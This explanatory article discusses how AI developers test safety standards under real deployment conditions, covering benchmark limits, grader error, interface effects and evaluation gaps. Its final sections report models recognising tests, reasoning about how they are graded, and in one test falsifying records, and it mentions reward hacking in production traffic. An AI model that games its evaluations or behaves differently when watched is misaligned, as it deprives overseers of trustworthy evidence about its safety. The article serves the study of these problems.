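# How AI developers test their safety standards under their own deployment conditions

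## What does it mean to test a safety standard under a developer's own conditions?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic develop large language models, programs that answer questions in text and increasingly carry out tasks with other software. Each company writes its own safety standards, which are rules about what it must show or do before and after releasing a model. A standard might limit how often the model gives dangerous medical advice, require a filter on questions about biological weapons, or require senior staff to review the model before release.

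Testing a safety standard means finding out whether following it achieves what the developer intended. Public benchmarks, which are published sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models, test every model on the same tasks, so they don't show how a model behaves in one company's product. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that developers rely on proxies because nobody can put a model in every situation it might meet, and that how well the results carry over to unfamiliar situations is still a research question. A developer that wants to know whether its standard works therefore has to test it in its own product, with its own users, tools and filters, or in a close imitation.

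### Results, safeguards and procedures

A standard can require a result. For example, a developer might require a model to give fewer than 20 unacceptable answers in every 100,000. *Measure*, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), advises organisations to define acceptable limits of this kind and to plan a correction for when a system exceeds them. Testing a model against such a standard means counting failures in a large sample of the kind of answers the limit covers. A thousand answers without a failure would prove little here, because a model exactly at the limit fails on average only once in 5,000 answers.

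A standard can instead require a safeguard, a measure that lowers the risk from a model in use, such as a filter. The developer then needs evidence that the filter runs on all the traffic the rule covers, and that it reduces harm when it runs. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons show why developers need to check coverage. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access through those platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the gap did not show up in the ordinary logs. Tests of the filters by themselves could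 have produced excellent results during those eleven months without revealing the gap.

Whether a filter runs is a separate question from whether it does more good than harm. A filter can run reliably and still make the product useless by blocking every request. In its guidance for grant applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks for tests that count as failures both harmful answers and refusals of requests the model should have met.

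Other standards require a procedure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by the company's own employees, and release. A model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Minutes and dates can show that a review took place, but showing that the reviews work requires knowing whether they ever change a decision and whether the changes were right. OpenAI reports that it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, so its standards have altered at least one release plan. It is much harder to establish whether the company holds back the right models, because nobody sees the harm that an unreleased model would have done, and a model that passed may cause harm only months later.

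A developer can follow a rule about filters or reviews exactly and still end up with a harmful product. Tests of these rules therefore tend to rely on outcomes, such as failures with and without the filter, or incidents among the models that passed the review.

### Deployment conditions

A model's failure rate depends on its deployment conditions. These are who the users are, what they ask for, the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before a conversation), the tools the model can use, the safeguards around it, and how long an interaction runs.

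Suppose a pharmacy chain offers its customers a chat assistant, and the developer's standard allows at most 20 dangerous answers about medicines per 100,000. Before launch, the developer asks the bare model 100,000 standalone questions about doses and counts five dangerous answers, well within the limit.

Then the chain, which wants short replies, writes a system prompt telling the model to answer in two sentences and to leave out advice to see a doctor unless the customer asks. Without that prompt, many of the model's answers were safe because of a warning in the third sentence. The figure of five describes the model without the prompt, and nobody has yet measured the model with it. Developers sometimes leave the system prompt out on purpose. Anthropic did so when it evaluated how its model Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, to get a clearer view of the model itself.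 That is a sensible way to study a model, but a standard for the consumer product has to be tested with the system prompt included.

Next the chain connects the assistant to its ordering system, so that it can look up a prescription and send a refill. The assistant can now write a correct and courteous message but order tablets of double the strength, so the test has to check the order as well as the reply, without shipping real tablets. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), an account of simulated customer service at the financial company Nubank, describes a compromise in which tools that change something returned invented responses in the correct format, while tools that only read information could stay live. The paper reports that this left the behaviour of the systems behind the tools, their delays and their side effects untested.

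Conversations also grow longer. A pharmacy customer asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller and gets the right answer. She then mentions a cold remedy with the same ingredient, and eight messages after that first answer she asks whether she can take two more painkillers tonight. Testing single questions could not expose a mistake at that point. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Anthropic is referring to people who extract harmful information by gradual escalation, but a customer with no such intent can encounter the same problem.

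Although the model stays the same throughout, by the end the developer can learn rather little about the product from the original 100,000 questions. Evaluations of agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools, are similarly sensitive to test conditions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) finds that trivial changes in the prompt, in the scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) or in the amount of text the model may process can flip a reported result. According to a summary by EPIC, a US privacy organisation, NIST advises developers to measure in conditions similar to those they expect and to document how the test setting differs from the deployment. Documenting the differences matters most where testing in similar conditions is impractical, as with the tablets.

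Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, happens under different conditions from public deployment. Employees may give the model access to code and company systems that a pharmacy customer could not, so a failure rate measured on the public product does not apply to internal use.

### The terms of measurement

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats a safety evaluation as an inference from a model's performance in a test to its behaviour under conditions the test did not include. The inference needs a sample large enough to separate a real difference from noise, and test inputs that represent those in deployment. It also needs some reason to think that a pass reflects a property of the model, since the model may simply have learned to pass the test.

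Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose the developer scored the pharmacy assistant by how often it declined to discuss doses. An assistant that declined everything would get a perfect safety score, but the customer with the two painkillers would have to guess. More technical tests can have the same flaw. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which offers a rubric for judging such tests, cites as an example of insufficient evidence a test of "autonomous replication" made up of isolated subtasks that nobody has joined end to end.

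External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test, which for a safety standard means in actual use. Anthropic advises grant applicants who want to make claims about a consumer chatbot not to test the model through the API, the interface that programmers use. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses "ecological validity" for the resemblance between test and deployment, and "inference validity" for the question of which claims a measurement can support. Even a sound test can be used to make a claim that is too broad for its results.

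Prevalence is how often a behaviour occurs in use. Serious failures are rare, so developers may state their prevalence per 100,000 responses. The OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 for one form of reward hacking (taking a shortcut to a good score) in GPT-5.4's production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks that the deployed model handles.

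A limit on failures means little unless it specifies whether it counts replies or conversations, because the two rates can differ greatly. Williams and colleagues labelled only the last reply in each conversation. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic fails the model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated interaction. If 20 in 100,000 replies are bad and these are distributed at random, about 200 in 100,000 ten-reply conversations contain at least one.

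A grader is the person or model that labels responses as acceptable or not under a fixed instruction. Graders sometimes miss bad responses and sometimes flag acceptable ones. Business Standard relays an example from Anthropic in which a model grader rates a response as safe because it includes a warning, although it also contains harmful information. False alarms distort the results more when the behaviour is rare. A grader that wrongly flags one acceptable reply in 1,000 adds about 100 apparent failures per 100,000 replies, five times the pharmacy's limit, even if the assistant makes no mistakes. Anthropic therefore asks researchers to compare their graders with human experts and report how often the two agree.

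Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It threatens external validity because, if a model behaves differently under test, the results may not show how it behaves in deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which has made reliable testing before release harder. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, encountered this problem with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that, given the model's higher awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment in either direction, as quoted in Transformer, a publication on AI.

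### What a failure rate of 4% on hard prompts means

Suppose that the developer of the pharmacy assistant also keeps a set of 1,000 deliberately hard prompts, and that the model fails 40 of them. Because the prompts were chosen to be hard, this 4% failure rate does not show that the model fails at 200 times the limit in deployment. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.5 includes scores on a similar set, made up of challenging examples from production data that OpenAI chose because existing models did not yet handle them ideally. OpenAI cautions that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

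To get from the 4% to a rate in use, one needs two more numbers. Let *p* be the share of real requests that are as hard as those in the set, and *e* the failure rate on all the others. Then

failure rate in use = *p* × 4% + (1 − *p*) × *e*.

Neither *p* nor *e* appears anywhere in the test result. With a few plausible values, the same 4% gives these failures per 100,000 answers:

| Share of hard prompts in use | No failures on ordinary prompts | 10 per 100,000 on ordinary prompts | 100 per 100,000 on ordinary prompts |
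|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 100.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 40 | 49.9 | 139 |

The highest figure is about 350 times the lowest. With a limit of 20, the assistant passes in two of the six cases. Where hard prompts are rare, the figure depends almost entirely on ordinary prompts, which the hard set deliberately excludes.

Even this calculation assumes that the 1,000 prompts resemble the hard requests customers send, and they may not. A set built from the failures of older models may also miss weaknesses that first appear in a new model. The test is still useful for tracking progress. If the failure rate on the same prompts falls from 4% to 2% in the next version, the developer has some evidence of improvement on known weaknesses. Stress tests can also reach dangerous cases that a random sample of traffic would almost never contain.

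The most direct way to measure the rate itself is to grade a random sample of real conversations, in which hard and ordinary requests occur in their true proportions. The result applies only to the traffic that was sampled. Williams and colleagues, for instance, excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with file attachments, and they say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

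### From proposal to adoption

A developer that takes these difficulties seriously will first treat a new standard as a proposal. Suppose the pharmacy's developer suspects that customers are taking products that contain the same ingredient, and proposes a filter that compares every answer about doses with the customer's recent purchases. Before testing the filter, the developer should write down what counts as a failure, which limit applies and how the grader will decide, because it is easy to justify a lenient definition after seeing the results.

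Then it measures the filter in the setting where the rule will apply, with the chain's system prompt, the ordering tool and conversations of realistic length. The testing can go in steps, starting with the tests that take the least time and effort. Nubank's teams ran batches of 100 simulated interactions in under ten minutes and caught failed tool calls before any customer encountered them. They based the decision to deploy on evaluation with real customers, which seems right given how much the simulation could not cover.

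The developer uses the measurement to decide whether to adopt the practice, revise it or drop it, and must be willing to drop it. If the filter blocks a tenth of legitimate questions and prevents no dangerous answers, the pharmacy is better off without it, however prudent it seems in theory.

Developers need to measure an adopted standard again when the model or its use changes. NIST lists changes in the operational setting and drift in the data or the model among the reasons for regular reassessment, and recommends comparing performance before and after deployment. The pharmacy would need to retest if it adopted a new model or expanded to a second country where the same drugs have other brand names. The comparison works only if the grading method stays the same, which is why Williams and colleagues reran the same fixed graders on real traffic after release. The test environment, however,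 may have to change. OpenAI observes that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial, so a developer that repeats last year's test on this year's model may no longer be measuring the same thing.

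## Why do public safety benchmarks not settle the question?

The public safety benchmark AIR 2024, for example, measures how often models refuse harmful requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The benchmark's list of risks comes from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. A language model wrote most of the prompts, and people reviewed them. Each prompt is a single message with no follow-up. Another model, GPT-4o, scores each answer 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an ambiguous response and 0 for harmful compliance. The published score, called the refusal rate, is the percentage of answers that get a 1.

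Public benchmarks give every model the same prompts, so outsiders can compare companies. Yu and colleagues reproduce AIR 2024 results for 20 models from ten developers, with refusal rates from 85% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet down to 25% for DBRX Instruct. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 63.5% in the earliest of four versions to 44% in the latest. Anyone with access to the models could have found that drop without the company's help. Outsiders can't check an internal evaluation this way, because the company writes the questions and can keep the results to itself.

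A benchmark can be too small to check a limit as strict as the pharmacy assistant's 20 dangerous answers per 100,000. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested resistance to attack with HarmBench, which contains 410 harmful behaviours. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that passed one attempt at each could still fail on about 730 of every 100,000 similar prompts, more than 35 times the pharmacy's limit.

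### What the benchmarks cover

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They searched a preprint library and the main conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics for papers that mention "benchmark" together with a term such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They read and coded the benchmarks in batches, and a second author cross-checked all the coding. They found no new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. This method is good for finding out which problems exist but less reliable for estimating how common they are, because the 210 are not a random sample of all safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues themselves call the counts indicative.

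Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for risks that researchers had already documented, with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of known jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). That is a large enough majority that a good deal of error in the counts would not change the overall pattern. Another 33 look for new ways to provoke a familiar kind of failure, for example by automatically rewriting prompts. Five test for problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely count as safety problems, such as a model doing worse on data unlike its training data. Two search for behaviour that nobody had predicted. Only 72 benchmarks name the risks they leave out.

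Developers can run a fixed set of prompts on each new model to check whether old jailbreaks work again. But a good result on known attacks does not show that the model is safe in general.

The format of the tests narrows coverage further, since 143 of the benchmarks use only single exchanges and so would miss a conversation like the pharmacy customer's about painkillers. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that risk can also build up across separate sessions when a system stores memories. A customer might wrongly say that her doctor approved a double dose, and the assistant might reuse the remark as fact a month later. The article is a perspective piece without new data, so it gives a reason to test for such failures but no estimate of how often they happen.

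To widen coverage, Yu and colleagues recommend that designers state which risks a benchmark excludes, add open-ended searches for new failures, and treat known weaknesses of machine learning as safety problems where they could cause harm. They turned their recommendations into a 37-item checklist and applied it to AIR 2024, which fully met seven items and partly met 15.

### From a refusal rate to a risk

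Safety engineers describe a risk by its likelihood and its severity, but most benchmarks report neither. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on the share of responses that pass or fail. On that measure, telling a customer to take a tablet at the wrong time of day counts as one failure, the same as recommending a fatal dose. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those justify their scale by citing earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy.

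Likelihood goes missing because the designers decide how many prompts each category gets, while real users ask for some things far more often than others. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category.

They take refusal rates from AIR 2024 and the shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real interactions with chatbots. In WildChat, 5.93% of requests concern sexual content, 0.79% violence or extremism, 0.14% hate or toxicity, and 0.05% self-harm. Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of the benchmark's prompts on sexual content and 84.8% of those on violence and extremism, which looks like much the same performance. After the correction, the model would comply with about 1,150 requests for sexual content per 100,000 queries and about 120 for violent or extremist content. (The paper's main text prints these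 two categories with their refusal rates and results exchanged. The arithmetic works only with the version in its appendix.)

Yu and colleagues say that this correction leaves the ranking of models unchanged. That is true within a category, but adding categories together can reverse the order, as their own figures for three models show:

| Model | Average refusal rate, four categories | Sexual content, per 100,000 queries | Violence or extremism | Hate or toxicity | Self-harm | Total |
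|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 89.6% | 1,150 | 120 | 7 | 1 | 1,278 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.1% | 1,850 | 136 | 13 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 82.9% | 1,174 | 164 | 25 | 5 | 1,368 |

Claude 3 Opus refuses more than the small Llama model on average, but its total number of failures is almost 50% higher because it is more permissive in the category users ask about most. Someone who is mainly concerned about self-harm would still prefer Opus, which has about a fifth as many failures in that category. Which model is safer therefore depends on what people ask and how bad each failure is, and AIR 2024's refusal rate accounts for neither.

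The corrected figures are still rough. Ambiguous responses count as failures, since only a clear refusal scores 1. The figures are also based on the assumption that a model fails as often on real requests as on benchmark prompts in the same category, which may not be true if the designers wrote harder or easier prompts than users do. WildChat's users also differ from the pharmacy's customers, who probably ask for little extremist content and a lot about doses, so the pharmacy's developer would have to replace WildChat's shares with shares from its own traffic. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the sampling bias and offer the method as a way to see order-of-magnitude differences.

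For severity they work through an example about copyright. The calculation multiplies five numbers:

- GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on HarmBench's copyright prompts under human-written jailbreaks, 0.6%;
- the share of real queries that use a known jailbreak pattern, about 1%;
- the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, about 0.2%, from 3,944 US cases a year against some two million takedown notices;
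- the yearly queries of a platform with 1,000 daily users, 3.65 million;
- a typical award of damages, $31,591.

The product is an expected liability on the order of $10,000 a year. Yu and colleagues had no figure for the share of jailbreak attempts that concern copyright, so they used the share of all jailbreaks instead. The last number is also questionable because it is the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale, whereas an expected loss requires the ordinary average, which a few awards in the millions raise far above the midpoint. If the awards follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the average is about 13 times the midpoint, and the estimate rises by the same factor. The exercise is useful for its list of missing quantities, because anyone who goes from a benchmark score to a claim about harm has assumed a value for each one.

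Their other worked example is a small benchmark of mental-health conversations with American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both gave responses below the required standard 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the OpenAI model's "potential-harm burden" is still about 14 times as large, because more teenagers use ChatGPT. They put ChatGPT's share of teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%, which gives 46,200 relevant interactions a month against 2,300. The burden per interaction is lower for the OpenAI model, at roughly 0.34 against 0.52. A public health agency deciding where to act first might want the total, while a parent choosing between the two products would want the figure per interaction. Neither figure measures observed harm. A language model graded the responses, and it agreed exactly with an expert on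 77% of 30 sampled items.

Besides this kind of calibration, Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers call their results observed frequencies rather than probabilities, justify their severity scales and report uncertainty. They also suggest adding a safety margin before applying a score to actual use, just as engineers build bridges to carry more than the expected load.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

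A score can also improve for reasons unrelated to a developer's safety work. In 2024 Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything other than a model's general capability. They used a standard statistical method to combine the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, into a single capability score for each model. Then they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on each safety benchmark and their ranking on capability, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

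Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks had a weak negative correlation with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, the habit of repeating back the answer a user seems to favour (−0.67). Ren and colleagues call presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety "safetywashing".

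Suppose a developer adopts a rule that every model must get extra truthfulness training, and its next model, which is also larger, scores higher on TruthfulQA. Customers may well get more accurate answers, but the developer cannot attribute the improvement to the rule, because the larger model would probably have scored higher anyway. To learn whether the rule works, the developer would have to compare the same model with and without the extra training.

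The exact correlations are dated because the models in the study, such as Llama-2 and Mixtral 8x22B, are several generations old. Those models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and the correlations may be smaller among today's leading models, which are closer in capability. Ren and colleagues advised repeating the measurement as training methods change. Yu and colleagues cited the result in 2026 as a reason to doubt that benchmark scores reflect safety, but they counted design features in their review and did not recompute the correlations.

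### What benchmark developers say about their own work

For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks about how they see such problems. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four of the developers worked in industry at the time and one in academia.

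The developers struggled to get people to agree on which responses to label harmful. The academic, who works on mental health, said even clinical psychiatrists found it hard to agree on what counts as harm. He held group discussions with his expert annotators and put them through several rounds of labelling. One industry participant treated disagreement as a defect to overcome, since a measure that changes with the person applying it cannot be valid. Another thought a benchmark should record the disagreement because stereotypes, for example, differ between parts of the world. If designers drop every prompt on which annotators disagree, a model can do well on the rest and still handle contested requests badly.

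A company can settle disputes over what counts as harm, for its own purposes, by writing a policy. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed a research scientist who could not use public safety benchmarks because his employer defined safety through its own policy. The drawback is that the company then decides both what counts as harm and whether it has caused any. With a public benchmark, people outside the company can choose the definition, although AIR 2024's list draws partly on companies' policies. Yu and colleagues found that only 79 of the 210 benchmarks ground their definitions in an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. They recommend that designers define each harm, say whose values the definition reflects, and ask the people affected whether the scenarios match their experience.

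Once a benchmark is public, its prompts can leak into the training data of later models. One of Li and colleagues' participants said that a prompt is valid only until its author shares it with anyone, and he gives each dataset he publishes an estimated expiry date. Suppose a model has learned safe answers to 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts and fails 5% of the other 700. Its measured failure rate is 3.5%, but it would fail 5% of fresh prompts of the same kind. This can happen without the developer intending it, and an outsider who sees only the score cannot tell how much of it comes from memorized answers.

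Three of the five cited saturation as a common reason for retiring a benchmark. A benchmark is saturated when nearly all models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes them. Users and their habits also change. One participant mentioned the recent spread of bad advice about the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. A benchmark from before that trend would be unlikely to cover it, though it could be among the year's most important topics for a pharmacy.

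These are accounts of experience, and the study did not measure how much any of the problems distorts scores. Only one of the five developers regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not revised theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of any reward. One had put his on a public platform and presented it at a conference, but never learned whether anyone used it.

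The industry participants did not use published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of deployed systems. They described constantly changing internal evaluations that draw on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), user logs and user feedback. Some were openly sceptical of public benchmarks, and one considered the benchmarks that corporations publicise to be part of a PR campaign.

Five interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their professional networks and social media, and they note that participants may have wanted to appear competent. Even a random sample of this size would prove little. If half of all industry practitioners ignored public benchmarks, four practitioners drawn at random would all ignore them one time in 16. The interviews do show that some people who build safety benchmarks set them aside in their own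 work and have plausible reasons for doing so.

### How companies use the scores

Hardy and colleagues' earlier, larger study looked at people who use benchmarks. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. Most of the interviews were about AI benchmarks in general, and safety benchmarks came up in only some of them.

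All 19 people used benchmarks to compare models. In research, a better score could be enough to call a new method an improvement. People in product and policy work needed to know whether a model was good enough to use, and they usually relied on other evidence to decide that. A low score was more likely to keep a model from being used than a high score was to get it approved. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people.

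Practitioners do not appear to ignore benchmark scores. Hardy and colleagues coded their transcripts and tagged ten passages as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and only two as describing a result without influence. The passages come from researchers as well as product staff, and some of the decisions were small. One software developer said he had never seen anyone decide on a launch because of a benchmark.

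Hardy and colleagues report that people in product and policy often considered benchmarks too weak for important decisions, even when their own organisation had built them for a specific task. Participants also wanted people to try the models, and one company had replaced automated tests with manual review because the differences it cared about were too subtle. The study has the usual weaknesses of interviews, including self-reporting, and few of the participants had decided against using benchmarks. But the point about internal benchmarks is important for a developer testing its own standard, because a fixed list of 500 questions about medicines, written by the pharmacy's own staff, can be as narrow and outdated as a public benchmark.

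### Can public and internal tests complement each other?

Li and colleagues propose that public benchmarks and internal evaluations should complement each other. They did not test this, but the evidence suggests how it might work.

A public benchmark could warn a developer that something has gone wrong with a new version of its model. Suppose the pharmacy's developer runs AIR 2024 on each new version and the refusal rate drops from 85% to 70%. The developer could not tell from the drop how many customers would get a dangerous answer, but it would have good reason to look for a mistake before release. One participant in Hardy and colleagues' study described coworkers who traced falling scores to an error and worked late to replace the version before launch. The pharmacy's developer would then use its internal evaluation to measure the failure rate with the pharmacy's system prompt, ordering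 tool and customers.

Disagreement between the public benchmark and the internal test could also be informative. If the assistant passes the benchmark but fails internally, the developer should believe the internal result about its own product, since the benchmark never included the ordering tool. If the assistant fails the benchmark but passes internally, the result is harder to interpret. The benchmark may contain requests that no pharmacy customer would make, or the company's internal test may be too easy. A company under pressure to launch will be tempted by the first explanation. A test designed by someone else is most useful here, because the company has to explain the bad result instead of not reporting it.

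Companies would also have to share information with benchmark designers. Li and colleagues suggest that bodies such as NIST collect feedback on how developers use benchmarks, and that industry and academia agree on when to update or retire them. Yu and colleagues recommend sampling prompts from real conversations. Both proposals are vulnerable to leakage, and using real conversations also raises privacy concerns. One participant in Hardy and colleagues' study kept his company's test data private so that no model provider could train on it. An independent body could slow leakage by keeping the prompts secret and replacing them regularly, but outsiders would then have to trust that body because they could no longer read the prompts themselves.

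To properly test whether public benchmarks complement internal tests, researchers would need the public score, the internal result and the failure rate in actual use for several models in the same product. If the public score and internal result together predicted the failure rate better than the internal result alone, the public benchmark would add information about safe use. If they did not, the benchmark would still let outsiders compare companies. Companies hold the data on failure rates in use, and outside researchers mostly cannot get it.

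## How far do test results differ from behaviour in use, and in which direction?

A model's failure rate in a test can differ from its rate in use for at least three reasons. The developer may have tested something other than the product, such as the model without the app around it. The test questions may be unlike the ones people ask. The model may also recognise the test and change its behaviour. Each of these can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use, and the size of the gap alone is not enough to identify the cause.

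The pharmacy assistant's developer could separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. Sending the same questions to the bare model and to the finished app would show the effect of the app. Replacing invented questions with customers' real ones would show the effect of the inputs, although real questions also look less like a test. Telling the model that it is being tested would help show how recognising a test affects its behaviour.

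### The same model through two interfaces

Researchers usually run benchmarks through an API, while most people use a chat website. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by comparing the ChatGPT website with OpenAI's API, using GPT-5.3 Instant for both. They drew 198 questions from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, and 203 from SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. They asked each question three times in each of four conditions (website or API, with web search on or off), and collected all 4,812 responses within a week to minimise the effect of product changes.

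With search off, the website was less accurate than the API on both benchmarks. The interfaces differed by only two or three percentage points, though the difference was statistically significant on SafetyBench. Turning search on lowered accuracy by up to eight points, and on one benchmark the website then did better than the API. A developer that tests through the API without search could therefore get a score higher or lower than its product would, depending on the test and on whether the product searches the web.

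A difference of two percentage points would hardly matter in a comparison of models, but it amounts to 2,000 answers per 100,000, a hundred times the pharmacy's limit on dangerous answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a wrong choice on a benchmark question is usually much less serious than a dangerous answer about medicines. Still, an interface effect that looks negligible in a benchmark score could easily decide whether a product meets a strict limit.

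Some of the variation was random. In the least consistent condition, the model changed its answer between identical runs on 21% of the prompts. To separate this randomness from the effect of the interface, Encarnación and colleagues compared the rate of disagreement between two runs on the same interface with the rate between a website run and an API run. A higher rate across interfaces would indicate an effect beyond chance. They found that the interface had a significant effect on consistency on SafetyBench.

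Accuracy scores also didn't capture differences that a user would notice. The model often refused a prompt in one setting and answered it in another. Even when the website and the API gave the same answer, they frequently cited different sources. For example, two pharmacy customers could be told the same correct dose, one with a link to the manufacturer's leaflet and the other with a link to a forum.

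The audit covers one model, single messages and users who had not logged in, so it leaves out the effects of stored memories and long conversations. It cites work on longer conversations by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), which also found differences between the API and the chat interface, in this case in how much ChatGPT pushed back and flattered. Encarnación and colleagues did not equalise the system prompts, because they wanted to examine each interface as customers get it, so they cannot say whether the system prompt, the moderation or some other layer caused the differences. The developer could find out by switching on one layer at a time.

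### Inputs that differ from real use

A test of the complete product can still mislead if its inputs differ from those in real use, even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a test in which a model designs a company's security systems and believes the job is real. If the real job differs from the one in the test, the result may not apply to it. The post calls this "eval-deployment mismatch".

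The pharmacy's developer might write 1,000 realistic questions, all in complete sentences and with the medicine named correctly. Real customers misspell names, describe a tablet by its colour or ask on behalf of a child without giving the child's weight. The test questions would give the model no sign that it was being tested, but they would miss the situations in which it is most likely to confuse two products.

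Tests can also leave out the person who has to act on the answer. A model's correct answers to difficult biology questions do not establish how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues addressed this in February 2026 with a randomised trial of novices doing laboratory work. Their primary result showed no significant benefit from access to language models. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about how much current models would help novices, and it does not rule out a modest benefit even from the older ones. The result is still a reason not to treat a model's score as a measure of what its users can achieve.

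The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that results from tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. The term covers all three causes, so a developer that finds such a gap still has to work out what to fix.

### How often models recognise a test

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early measurement from 2025. Needham and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents. The two human reviewers scored almost 1 on the agent transcripts. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests.

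A model that can identify a test when asked might do ordinary work without considering whether it is being tested. Researchers therefore also read the reasoning that models write out before they act. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, searched this reasoning in o3, an older OpenAI model, for metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. For example, a model might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grading or never decides whether it is in a test.

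During one stage of o3's training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. That stage was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tasks. On tests of ability, the rate of such remarks stayed at zero, although metagaming in the broader sense increased there too.

Later training did not reliably remove metagaming. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the end of an earlier training stage and release. In a test that asked the model to record values above a permitted limit, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsified records and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell whether the larger drops mean the model learned to behave well for good reasons or merely stopped writing down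 its thoughts about grading.

Such reasoning was far rarer in real use. The post, on OpenAI's research blog, reports confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT replies. These two rates cannot be compared with each other because they come from different models and count different units. Williams and colleagues found a similar contrast with GPT-5.2. A detector labelled 98.9 to 100% of traditional test runs as tests, but only 5.4% of production traffic. Replaying real conversations brought the rate close to that of production. These results show that traditional tests are easy to tell from real use, but they do not establish that the model behaves differently in them.

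Models seem to be recognising tests more often. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Counts based on models' written reasoning are also likely to be too low. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that a model may recognise a test and act on that without saying so, and anyone monitoring only its output will then miss it. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

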